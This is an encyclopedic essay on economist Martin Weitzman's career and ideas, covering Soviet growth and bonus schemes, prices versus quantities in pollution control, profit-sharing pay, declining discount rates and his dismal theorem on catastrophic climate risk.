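# Martin Weitzman: his career and his economics of growth, uncertainty and catastrophe

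## Weitzman's career from Soviet planning to climate change

Martin L. Weitzman (1942–2019) was an American economist who taught at Yale, MIT and Harvard. He was a theorist who reduced practical questions to a few equations and worked out what they implied for policy. His best-known results concern the choice between taxing pollution and capping it, the weight a government should give to the far future, and the economics of climate catastrophe. He also published on macroeconomics, labour, finance and technological change, and Stavins and Wagner (2024), in *Martin L. Weitzman (1942–2019)*, call him "exceptionally broad-based". In much of this work, someone has to set a rule today without knowing something that will determine whether the rule was a good one, a problem Weitzman first met in the Soviet Union.

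Weitzman came from New York City. His mother died when he was an infant, and he spent several years in foster care before being adopted, according to the Harvard faculty's tribute, *Martin L. Weitzman, 77* (Harvard Gazette, 2021). He took a BA in mathematics and physics at Swarthmore College in 1963, an MS in statistics and operations research at Stanford in 1964, and a PhD in economics at MIT in 1967. Robert Solow, whose growth model explains a country's output by its capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology, chaired his dissertation committee. Weitzman then taught at Yale until 1972, at MIT until 1989, and at Harvard until 2018, when he became an emeritus and research professor.

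Weitzman's first field was comparative economic systems, the study of how planned and market economies work and perform. The field has nearly disappeared from economics departments, and most planned economies no longer exist. He taught himself most of his Russian, became fluent, and spent a Guggenheim fellowship in the USSR in 1970–71, according to his *Vita* (2014).

### Why Soviet growth slowed

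Soviet output grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1928 to 1970, excluding the war years, but by only 2 percent a year in the early 1980s. Economists were already arguing about a slowdown in the 1960s. They usually estimated how much growth came from extra capital and workers, and called the rest productivity growth. By this measure, Soviet productivity growth was declining, which looked like evidence against central planning.

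The reckoning depends on how well machines can stand in for workers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is zero, a machine without an operator produces nothing. If it is one, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula that most analysts used, 1 percent more capital always adds the same percentage to output, however many machines each worker already has. In a 1970 paper, "Soviet Postwar Economic Growth and Capital Labor Substitution", Weitzman estimated the elasticity from Soviet data where others had assumed it. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, gives the result as 0.403, with this formula for output:

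Y = A[hK^(−p) + (1 − h)L^(−p)]^(−1/p)

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. Weitzman estimated h at 0.639 and p at 1.481, which gives a low elasticity, 1/(1 + p), of about 0.40. When capital and labour both have an index value of 1, 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.64 percent. If capital per worker doubles, the same 1 percent increase adds only 0.39 percent, and if it doubles again, 0.19 percent. Growth will therefore slow in a country that adds machines much faster than workers, even if its technology keeps improving as fast as before. Weitzman attributed the Soviet slowdown to these diminishing returns to capital rather than to a collapse in productivity.

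Later estimates by the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, which Popov (2006) reprints in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, show how much measured Soviet productivity growth depends on this one number. With an elasticity of one, growth falls from 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s to 0.8 percent in the 1960s, 0.1 percent in the 1970s and −0.2 percent in 1980–87. With an elasticity of 0.4, it barely changes over the same four periods, at 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.1 percent.

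Allen concedes that Weitzman's explanation fits the data. When he put Weitzman's formula and the historical investment rates into a simple growth model, the result came within 10 percent of actual Soviet output per head in 1989. He still rejects the explanation, largely because of Japan. In 1989 the two countries were investing similar shares of output, 35 percent in the USSR and 38 percent in Japan. Japan had been poorer than the USSR in 1950, but by 1989 it was two and a half times as rich. Estimates for Japan and other advanced market economies put the elasticity at one or above, and it is hard to see why the technology of steelmaking should differ under socialism. Allen concludes that the figure of 0.4 is "an illusion". Estimating it with this kind of formula assumes that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and Soviet firms did not. Between 1975 and 1985 the capital stock of the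 Soviet iron and steel industry rose by 55 percent and its output by only 10 percent. Waste on that scale lowers the estimated elasticity even if machines can readily replace workers.

Scholars agree less on what the waste consisted of. Allen blames the planners for modernising old plants instead of building new ones, and for spending heavily on Siberian minerals. Popov thinks nearly the opposite, that planners kept building new plants and let the old equipment wear out, because replacing it meant stopping production and missing the current target.

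The statistical evidence has been disputed. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, supported the low elasticity. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their work that substantially changed its results. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but said that a modified model still pointed to low substitution. Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, traced the slowdown to the falling efficiency of capital, especially structures, and suggested that many structures stood unfinished and idle. So Weitzman was right that extra capital was adding less and less to Soviet output, but his formula doesn't account for bad investment decisions, which now look like a large part of the reason.

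He continued to work with Soviet data after moving to MIT. Other researchers had concluded that machinery imported from the West made a disproportionately large contribution to Soviet growth, a sensitive subject during the Cold War. In *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, Weitzman (1979) counted each rouble of Western machinery as w roubles of domestic machinery and found that the data ruled out few values of w. For industry as a whole, in one version of the test, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −28 to 24. He concluded that there was no evidence of any difference between Western and domestic machinery. This was fair, but Western machinery made up less than 2 percent of the industrial capital stock in 1975, so a test on industry-wide totals could easily have missed a real advantage.

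### Targets and bonuses

Weitzman's other Soviet papers deal with the planner's ignorance. A ministry cannot know what every factory can produce, and a factory knows little about the rest of the economy. *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets* (Weitzman 1970) models a planning process in which the centre passes information to firms in the form of quotas. Manove and Weitzman (1978) explain that planners have to set crude quotas, in tons of steel, because planning each type and grade would mean handling hundreds of thousands of items.

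A simpler difficulty is that managers lie. A manager whose bonus depends on beating a target gains by persuading the ministry that the factory can do very little. In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus formula meant to prevent this, and Weitzman (1976) worked out its logic in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

The scheme has three stages. First the ministry names a tentative target and a tentative bonus, say 100 tons and 1,000 roubles. Then the enterprise may choose a different target, and its planned bonus moves by a rate β for every ton of the change. Finally the enterprise produces. It gains a smaller rate α for each ton above its own target and loses a larger rate γ for each ton below. Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it, so take α = 7, β = 10 and γ = 13 roubles. For a manager who knows that the factory can make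 120 tons, the choices look like this:

| Target the manager announces | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 120 tons | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 120 tons | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 130 tons | 1,300 | −130 | 1,170 |

The manager earns the most by telling the truth. If output is uncertain, he earns the most on average by choosing the target that the factory will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). With the rates above, that probability is one half. Raising the penalty γ to 19 increases it to three quarters, so a ministry can get targets that are more likely to be met by punishing shortfalls harder.

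This assumes the manager cares only about the average bonus. Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and economists allow for this by using expected utility, which is the average well-being over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A manager who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk announces a lower target. Weitzman also worked out that β should match the social value of a ton promised in advance, α the value of a ton delivered unexpectedly, and γ the damage done by a promised ton that is not delivered. He saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these rates.

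Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but reserved judgement on how it would work. He already saw one weakness. If planners raise next year's demands on any factory that does well this year (the "ratchet principle"), managers still have a reason to hold back. The new system was supposed to fix its terms for five years at a time, which eased this problem but did not remove it. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides for a university course that the scheme did not work in practice. That is weak evidence, though it is consistent with Weitzman's caveat. Weitzman thought the idea might be useful elsewhere, for instance in American government contracts, where a firm that bears part of any overrun and keeps part of any saving gains by padding its first cost estimate.

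Weitzman's work on planning also led to "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), one of the most frequently cited papers in environmental economics. In it, he compared two ways a planner could direct a factory: telling it how much to make, or setting a price and letting it decide. He concluded that the better choice depends on how steeply marginal cost and marginal benefit (the cost and benefit of one more unit) change as output rises. Economists soon asked the same question about pollution. In the 1980s Weitzman turned to unemployment and inflation, and proposed in *The Share Economy* that firms pay workers a share of revenue or profit instead of a fixed wage.

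### The turn to the environment

Weitzman had published a little on natural resources in the 1970s, but the environment became his main subject in the 1990s, after he moved to Harvard. The standard tool in this field is cost-benefit analysis, which means judging a policy by adding up its expected costs and benefits in money or an equivalent. This works fairly well for a bridge, but it is harder to apply to the environment, because a vanishing species has no market price and much of the damage from a warmer climate will fall on people who are not yet alive.

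Conservation budgets cannot save every species, and Robert Stavins writes in *An Intellectual Biography of Martin Weitzman* that Weitzman sensed ecologists were unwilling or unable to rank what was worth saving. Weitzman's papers on diversity from 1992 onward offered a way to do so and included an application to cranes. "The Noah's Ark Problem" (1998) presents a rule for choosing which animals to board when the ark is too small for all of them. The rule ranks each species by adding its distinctiveness to the direct value people place on it, multiplying the sum by how much protection improves its chance of survival, and dividing by the cost of protection.

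Green national accounting tries to correct gross domestic product, which counts a factory's output but ignores its smoke. Weitzman had written about how national product relates to welfare as early as 1976, and in the 1990s he sat on the National Research Council panel that produced *Nature's Numbers* (1999), a report on bringing the environment into the national accounts. The panel's chairman, the Yale economist William Nordhaus, later credited Weitzman with the insight that pollution should be subtracted from national output and that, when it is, environmental regulation turns out to have raised true growth.

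Weitzman returned to the comparison of prices and quantities in his work on fisheries. He served on the Committee on Natural Resources in Iceland, which limits its catch by quota. In a 2002 paper he compared quotas with a fee on each ton landed when nobody knows how many fish there are, and found that the fee worked better. The marginal cost of catching another ton rises as fish become scarcer, and boats stop fishing once that cost reaches what they would earn from the ton after paying the fee, so they stop earlier in a bad year. A quota set in advance allows the same catch however many fish there are. He assumed that the regulator is unsure only about the stock, and uncertainty about fishing costs could weaken the case for a fee.

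Weitzman's work on climate change involved the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. $100 of damage a century from now counts for about 76 cents at a rate of 5 percent and about $37 at 1 percent. Weitzman argued that the rate should be lower for effects further in the future. He later studied the possibility of catastrophe. Under his dismal theorem of 2009, the value of guarding against disaster can grow without limit. In between, he wrote "Recombinant Growth" (1998), which presents a model in which new ideas come from pairing old ones.

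He and Stavins ran the Harvard Seminar on Environmental Economics and Policy together for 26 years, through more than 400 sessions. They disagreed about carbon taxes, which Weitzman thought were clearly better than tradable permits, and about the 2015 Paris climate agreement, where Weitzman focused on what was missing. Stavins admits he never changed Weitzman's mind.

### Books and honours

Weitzman published more than 90 articles and three books:

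- *The Share Economy* (1984), a short book for general readers, with translations into seven languages.
- *Income, Wealth, and the Maximum Principle* (2003), a text for advanced students on the mathematics of allocating resources over time.
- *Climate Shock* (2015), which he wrote with his former student Gernot Wagner and which does without a single equation.

The Econometric Society elected him a fellow in 1976 and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1986. The Association of Environmental and Resource Economists gave him its award for a "Publication of Enduring Quality" three times, first in 1996. In 2010 he won the 20th Anniversary Prize of the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian research institute. He won the Leontief Prize and the Erik Kempe Prize in 2011 and the John Kenneth Galbraith Award in 2013.

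Colleagues expected him to win the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Economist Martin Weitzman, Known for Climate Change Scholarship, Dies at 77*. It went to Nordhaus and to Paul Romer, a theorist of economic growth. Weitzman died on August 27, 2019, aged 77.

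## Price and quantity controls, profit-sharing pay and discounting the distant future

### Setting a price or a quantity

A government that wants cleaner air can tax each ton of pollution or cap the number of tons. If it knew exactly what firms would have to spend on cleaning up, the choice would not matter, because for every cap there is a tax that leads to the same emissions. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman saw no general reason for Western economists' tendency to prefer the tax. He noted that companies almost never run their divisions by posting internal prices and leaving managers to maximise profit, and that Ford and General Motors had tried this on a small scale and given up.

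Any difference between the two methods has to come from what the regulator does not know. In Weitzman's model it announces a single price or a single quantity before it learns what clean-up costs, and then has to live with the result for a while. Under a fixed price, firms do less when costs turn out high and more when they turn out low. Under a fixed quantity they do the same amount whatever it costs. Neither outcome is quite right, and Weitzman worked out which comes closer on average. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

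Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the shock to marginal cost, which measures how far off the regulator's estimate is likely to be. C″ is the slope of marginal cost. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit of clean air is worth less than the one before. A price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a quantity is better if it is flatter.

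Suppose the regulator expects marginal cost and marginal benefit to meet at a price of 10, but marginal cost will turn out either 2 higher or 2 lower, with equal chances. Then σ² is 4. Let marginal cost rise by 2 with every extra unit of clean-up, so that C″ is 2. If costs turn out 2 higher, firms facing a price of 10 do one unit less than planned, while firms under a quota change nothing. The ideal response lies somewhere in between, depending on how fast marginal benefit falls:

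| When costs turn out 2 higher | Flat benefits (B″ = −1) | Steep benefits (B″ = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal change in clean-up | −0.67 | −0.40 |
| Change under a price | −1 | −1 |
| Change under a quota | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a price | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Loss under a quota | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Advantage of a price (Δ) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

When costs turn out 2 lower, the changes go the other way and the losses are the same. The regulator's uncertainty about benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it does equal harm under either method, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

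Marginal benefits fall steeply in emergencies. If a rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, offering a price for flights and waiting to see how many turn up would be reckless, even though it would find the cheapest planes. Marginal benefits also fall steeply for specialised industrial parts, a case Weitzman knew from his Soviet research. A shortage of one type of ball bearing can idle every factory further down the line, while a surplus sits in a warehouse. Weitzman also noticed that as the marginal benefit curve gets steeper, or the marginal cost curve gets flatter, the loss from wrongly choosing price controls over quantity controls grows without limit. Wrongly choosing quantity controls can cause losses that large only in much rarer conditions.

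The case for a price is stronger when there are many producers. If three similar firms whose costs vary independently replace the single producer in the steep example, Δ goes from −0.5 to +0.5, because a price shifts work towards whichever firm turns out to be cheapest. Tradable permits also do this, since firms with high costs will buy permits from firms with low ones, so the argument favours a price over fixed quotas for each firm but not over a modern cap-and-trade system.

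One objection to Weitzman's comparison is that a regulator need not choose between one price and one quantity. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2002 that a tax whose rate rises with total emissions, in line with the damage, would do better than either. Weitzman had conceded in 1974 that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only these two, but he defended the restriction on the practical grounds that both are simple, people understand them, and governments use them.

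### Carbon taxes and tradable permits

Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for more than a century, so what the world emits in five or ten years is a tiny fraction of the stock that does the damage. Emitting somewhat more or less in that time hardly changes the harm from the last ton. The marginal benefit of cutting emissions is therefore almost flat, while the marginal cost rises, and by the slope rule a tax wins easily. Richard Newell and William Pizer reached this conclusion in 2003, and Weitzman agreed. (An obituary column from 2019, Bloomberg Opinion's *Not All Economists Are Corporate Shills*, credits him with an argument for cap-and-trade over carbon taxes, which is close to the reverse of his view.)

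Supporters of permits often reply that firms can save permits for later years or borrow against future ones, which softens a rigid cap. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) shows that in a simple two-period model this flexibility is never the best choice, because whenever it improves on a fixed cap, a fixed price is better still. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019), written with Torben Mideksa, extends the slope rule to several governments whose pollution crosses borders. If the governments' uncertainties are independent, each does best to apply the rule to its own costs and benefits.

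Stavins (2019), in *Carbon Taxes vs. Cap and Trade*, argues that the choice between a tax and tradable permits matters less than the details of their design. Auctioning permits can raise as much money as a tax, and exempting each firm's first tons from a tax amounts to giving out free permits. The use of the revenue, which the slope rule leaves out, can also matter a great deal. By one estimate he cites, giving all the permits away costs society three times as much as auctioning them and using the proceeds to cut corporate tax rates.

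There is also a more basic problem with applying the rule to carbon dioxide. In a footnote to the 1974 paper, Weitzman worked out what happens if costs and benefits move together. Firms facing a price do less clean-up when it is unexpectedly expensive. If clean-up is also unexpectedly valuable then, they cut back at the wrong time, which favours a quantity control. Stavins developed the point in 1996, but no one applied it to the climate until more than twenty years later.

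Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, found that with a pollutant that accumulates, costs and benefits move together automatically. Suppose an invention makes it cheaper to cut emissions. It will still be cheaper in twenty years' time, so future emissions will be lower, less carbon dioxide will build up, and a ton emitted today will do less harm than anyone expected. The ideal response to the invention is then a smaller cut in today's emissions than firms paying a fixed tax would make. In the simplest version of their model, a tax is better only if

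b/f < 1 − 2φ

where b is the slope of marginal damage, f is the slope of the marginal cost of cutting emissions, and φ is the fall in marginal damage for each dollar by which marginal cost falls. For carbon dioxide b/f is close to zero. So if an invention makes cuts $10 a ton cheaper, a cap is better once the same invention lowers the damage from a ton by more than $5.

The choice between a tax and a cap depends heavily on how fast technology spreads. If firms take up only part of an invention within the current five-year policy period, costs fall little now but future emissions fall a lot, which makes φ larger. In Karp and Traeger's main calibration, a tax is better if firms adopt more than 30 percent of an invention within the period. Their estimate, based on patents and emissions, is about 30 percent, so a tax and a cap perform roughly equally well. If the climate is more sensitive to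 emissions than they assume, the threshold rises to 53 percent, and if damage also grows faster with temperature, a cap is always better. A cap is also better in every case when they reduce the pure rate of time preference, the part of the discount rate that reflects impatience, from 1.5 to 0.5 percent.

Weitzman's slope rule still works for pollution that disperses quickly, but flat marginal benefits are not enough to justify his confidence in a tax on carbon dioxide.

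### Sharing revenue with workers

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Western economies had high unemployment and high inflation at the same time. Weitzman blamed the fixed wage for much of this. An employer who pays a fixed wage hires until the last worker brings in only as much money as he or she costs. When sales fall, some workers bring in less than they cost and lose their jobs. In *The Share Economy* (1984), Weitzman proposed paying workers a share of the firm's revenue to prevent these layoffs.

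A firm with ten workers and revenue of 360 that pays out two thirds of its revenue gives each worker 24. Suppose an eleventh worker would add 24 to revenue. At a fixed wage of 24, the firm would gain nothing by hiring that worker. Under revenue sharing, its pay bill would rise by only 16, two thirds of the extra revenue, and it would keep 8. It would gain from hiring as long as each new worker added anything to revenue. If a slump then cut prices by 10 percent, the eleventh worker would bring in only 21.6. A firm paying the fixed wage would lose 2.4 by keeping that worker, while one sharing revenue would pay out 14.4 and still keep 7.2.

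Weitzman also expected lower inflation, because firms that gain from every extra sale have a reason to produce more and hold prices down. He pointed to the Japanese bonus system as a working example, according to Bloomberg Opinion, and thought that firms sharing revenue would be more attentive to their workers' needs. In 1985 the New York Times ran an editorial about the plan, calling it the "best idea since Keynes" in the headline, Stavins recalls.

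The obvious objection is that the ten existing workers have good reason to resist hiring an eleventh. With eleven workers, revenue is 384 and the pay bill is 256, or 23.27 each, so each of the ten loses 0.73. Long-serving staff, who are usually the last to lose their jobs in a slump, would give up a secure wage and get little in return.

Weitzman replied that this treats the workers' share as fixed. Firms that always want more staff have to compete for them, which would push the share up until pay was about the same as under a wage system. He accepted that no single workforce had much reason to adopt profit-sharing first, since the benefits of full employment go mostly to other people, and he wanted the government to encourage the change by taxing shared income more lightly. His reply is more convincing for the long run than for the months after a burst of hiring, when the existing workers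 would still be earning less.

Studies of profit sharing give the employment argument mixed support. The theory requires employers to ignore the profit share when they work out what another worker will cost. In a 1990 study of British companies, Sushil Wadhwani and Martin Wall found no evidence that they did. Douglas Kruse found in 1991 that American manufacturers with profit sharing cut fewer jobs in downturns. But most real schemes add a modest bonus to an ordinary wage, so these studies are a weak test of a plan in which most or all of a worker's pay would move with the firm's revenue.

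### Why the discount rate should fall with time

The discount rate affects the economics of climate change more than almost any other choice, and economists have never agreed on it. In 1998 Weitzman asked what a government should do if it doesn't know the right rate.

Suppose the rate will turn out to be either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal chances, and will then stay there for good. It seems natural to use the average, 4 percent. Weitzman argued that analysts should instead average the discount factors, meaning the value today of a future dollar at each possible rate. For a benefit of $1,000, with continuous compounding, the results are:

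| Years from now | Value today at 1% | Value today at 7% | Average value | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | $50 | under 1 cent | $25 | 1.2% |

At a constant 4 percent, the benefit a century away would be worth only $18. The effective rate falls because the 7 percent case soon adds almost nothing to the average, so the 1 percent case determines it. This requires the uncertainty to last. If a fresh coin toss set the rate every year, high and low rates would mostly cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just under 4 percent at any horizon.

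The French economist Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead of present ones, which also seems reasonable, leads to the opposite policy. Suppose the project costs $100 today and pays $1,000 in a century. By Weitzman's method, that payment is worth $184 today, so the project should go ahead. But the government could invest the $100 instead. It would grow to $272 at 1 percent and to nearly $110,000 at 7 percent, an average of about $55,000. Since that is far more than $1,000, the project looks like a very bad investment. Averaging future values gives an effective rate that rises with time, to 4.4 percent over 10 years, 6.3 percent over 100 and 6.8 percent over 300.

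Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, published in 2010. Both methods had counted a dollar as equally valuable whichever rate turned out to be right. But if capital earns 7 percent for a century, people will be enormously rich by the end, and another dollar will mean very little to them. Gollier and Weitzman therefore weighted each case by how much an extra dollar would add to well-being.

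With those weights the two methods give the same rate, which falls with time towards the lowest possible value. In one standard case, where a given percentage rise in consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, Weitzman's original figures are exactly right. The 7 percent case in the example then gets only a quarter of 1 percent of the weight in Gollier's calculation. The $100 investment grows to a weighted average of $542, so the project that pays $1,000 is the better choice after all. EAERE, the European association of environmental economists, gave the pair its Erik Kempe Award for the paper.

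In *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2009) used similar weights and found that they could lower distant rates significantly, because people fear a permanent collapse in productivity. Gollier agreed only in part. In *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (2016), he objected that no general account of social preferences supports Weitzman's simple averaging rule. The rule leaves out consumption, but what matters is how future interest rates and future consumption move together. The numbers in the table are therefore much less secure than the general case for a falling rate.

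### The survey of economists and its use

In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman replaced the coin toss with a survey. He asked economists what interest rate, after inflation, they would use to weigh the costs and benefits of slowing climate change. He received 2,160 answers from 48 countries, ranging from −3 to 27 percent. The mean was just under 4 percent and the most common answer was 2. The answers roughly fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, and this leads to a simple formula for the rate to apply in year t:

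R(t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

This time μ is the mean of the answers (3.96 percent) and σ their standard deviation (2.94 percent). Because the answers differ, the rate falls over time, from about 4 percent at the start to 1.9 percent after 50 years, 1.2 percent after 100 and 0.5 percent after 300.

Weitzman's question to the economists did not distinguish between ethical views and forecasts of future interest rates, and the formula depends on which they thought they were giving. Freeman and Groom point out in *Positively Gamma Discounting* that if the economists were expressing ethical views, their disagreement is real and the discount rate can fall quickly. If they were forecasting, each answer is an estimate of the same thing, so collecting more answers reduces the uncertainty and the rate falls much more slowly. The ethical reading triples the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by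 one more ton of emissions.

Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, looked beyond economists and used a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries. They calculated the social cost of carbon separately for each person's patience and attitude to risk. The average was $30.50 per ton of carbon, compared with $5.40 for a single person with average preferences. A minority of very patient people accounts for most of the gap. Its size is uncertain because the survey didn't ask about discount rates, so the researchers had to infer them by matching the answers to a separate survey of economists. Under other assumptions, the ratio of the two figures ranged from 2.7 to 195.

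Governments have adopted the idea in a simplified form. In 2003 the British Treasury introduced a schedule that starts at 3.5 percent and falls in steps to 1 percent for effects more than 300 years away. France had also adopted declining rates by 2014, when Cropper, Freeman and colleagues considered in *Declining Discount Rates* whether the United States should do the same. Gollier lists Norway as another country that uses them. American guidance issued in 2023 allowed lower rates for the distant future, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal, which restored the earlier standard rates of 3 and 7 percent.

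The change makes little difference for most public projects. Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* puts the point where it starts to matter at about 50 years. This is a fair guide to the British schedule, which keeps its starting rate for the first 30 years, but the change matters sooner when disagreement about the discount rate is wider. With equal chances of 1 and 7 percent, the effective rate over 50 years is already down to 2.3 percent.

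## The dismal theorem on catastrophic risk

In 2005 the British government asked Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, to review the economics of climate change. Ackerman (2007) writes in *Debating Climate Economics* that nothing in Stern's background suggested a radical report. But the Stern Review, published in late 2006, recommended cutting emissions by about 3 percent a year, starting almost immediately. Most economists who had studied the question wanted a slow start and stricter limits later.

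Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced the disagreement to the discount rate. Economists often build this rate from a formula by Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ the part of it that reflects impatience, g the growth of consumption per person, and η a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Stern used 0.1 percent for δ, 1.3 percent for g and 1 for η, which gives 1.4 percent. Weitzman thought most economists would accept 2 percent for δ, 2 percent for g and 2 for η, which gives 6 percent. At 6 percent, a loss a century away counts for a hundredth as much as it does at 1.4 percent. Suppose spending 1 percent of GDP today would prevent a loss of 5 percent of GDP in 100 years. Each dollar spent would bring $4.50 of benefits under Stern's numbers and about 10 cents under Weitzman's.

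William Nordhaus (1941–2026) made the same complaint in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), concluding that the case for extreme immediate action depended on a near-zero rate of impatience. Weitzman agreed about the arithmetic but thought Stern was right to worry about uncertainty. Stern had written at length about collapsing ice sheets and methane from thawing permafrost, which the usual models could hardly represent. Weitzman suspected that this worry had entered Stern's calculation indirectly, through the low discount rate. He preferred to deal with catastrophe directly, by treating money spent on slowing climate change as an insurance premium.

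### How a thin tail becomes a fat one

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, worked this idea into a theorem. His model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1. Future consumption is C, after subtracting all damage from climate change, and Y is its natural logarithm. How much would society give up today for one more unit of consumption in the future, if that unit were certain to arrive? The answer is

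E[M] = βE[C^(−η)] = βE[e^(−ηY)]

where E means the average over all outcomes, β allows for impatience, and η now also measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation s are both known. Then E[M] = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. Thousands of economic papers rely on formulas like this one.

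In practice nobody knows s. This is structural uncertainty: analysts are unsure of the process that produces the outcomes, as well as of the outcome itself. They have to infer s from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman started from a prior, a statement of belief before seeing the data, in which the weight on each value of s is proportional to s^(−k). He then updated it with the observations and averaged over every value of s that remained possible. The bell curve turns into a Student-t distribution:

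f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + k)/2)

Here v is the variance in the sample. The two curves look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t gives extreme outcomes a much higher probability. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700 under the Student-t and about 1 in 3.5 million under the normal distribution. A few observations cannot rule out that the true spread is much wider than the sample's, and this possibility accounts for most of the extra risk. The Student-t has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

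E[M] averages the value of an extra unit of consumption, e^(−ηY), over the possible values of Y. With a fat tail, the probability shrinks only as a power of the distance as Y falls, while the value grows exponentially, so the growth in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability. With η = 2, ten observations and a sample standard deviation of 0.5, each equal step down in Y adds less to the average as the loss of consumption rises from about 40 percent to 99.3 percent. Beyond that point each step adds more than the last, so the average is infinite. With 100 observations, the contributions don't start rising again until consumption is down to a fraction that starts with 21 zeros after the decimal point, but the average is still infinite.

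The result also holds when the starting distribution is not normal. In his proof, Weitzman writes Y as μ + sz, where z is a shock of standard size. For any bad shock (a negative z), the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with s. The probability that s is very large falls only as s^(−(n + k)), which is again too slow to offset the exponential growth. More data increase n, but no finite amount changes the outcome.

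### Putting a floor under consumption

To get a usable answer, Weitzman assumed a survival level of consumption, D, below which people die. He tied D to a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. For an individual this value is very roughly 100 times a year's consumption. For civilisation, or for life on Earth, Weitzman thought λ must be much higher, though he did not claim to know how much. The two are related by

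D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

When η is 2, this is 1/(1 + λ). The dismal theorem states that for any n and k, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. With a floor, the value of a sure unit of future consumption is finite, but no amount of data sets an upper limit on it that holds for every λ.

Weitzman's numerical example takes η = 2, λ = 1,000 and a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. With today's consumption set to 1, the floor D is then 1/1,001. Well-being is 1/D − 1/C for anyone whose consumption C is above the floor, and zero for the dead. It is 1,001 − 1 = 1,000 at today's consumption, and the risk of catastrophe reduces its expected value to 995. Society would be no worse off paying to remove the risk completely as long as 1,001 − 1/C stayed at or above 995. It could therefore let C fall to one sixth, giving up about 83 percent of its consumption.

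The share depends only on λ times the probability. At λ = 100, the figure for an ordinary human life, it drops to 33 percent, and at λ = 10,000 it rises to 98 percent. The example also ignores discounting and assumes that the payment removes the whole risk, which no climate policy could do. Weitzman used it to argue that economists had been quarrelling over discount rates when a more important question was how bad things could get. He was not proposing to spend 83 percent of world income.

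### The chance of extreme warming

The theorem matters in practice only if catastrophe is reasonably plausible. Weitzman began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and cited 22 studies. Weitzman took the level of warming that had a 5 percent chance of being exceeded in each study, and the average was 7°C. From the same studies he judged the chance of exceeding 10°C to be about 1 percent.

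He then added carbon released by the warming itself, from permafrost, soils and the seabed. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − G), where G measures how strongly warming causes further warming. A study by Margaret Torn and John Harte suggested adding 0.067 to G. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5 percent chance of warming by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

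Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to averaging the studies' upper limits. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the second contains nearly all the information, and averaging their upper limits gives a figure that is far too high. The right method is to combine the evidence first and then work out the limit. Weitzman (2009) had already replied to this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, saying that most climate scientists regarded the studies as different models, not as repeated samples from the same one. He added that he would still be disturbed if the chance of exceeding 6.4°C, the median of the studies' upper limits, were 2 percent instead of 5.

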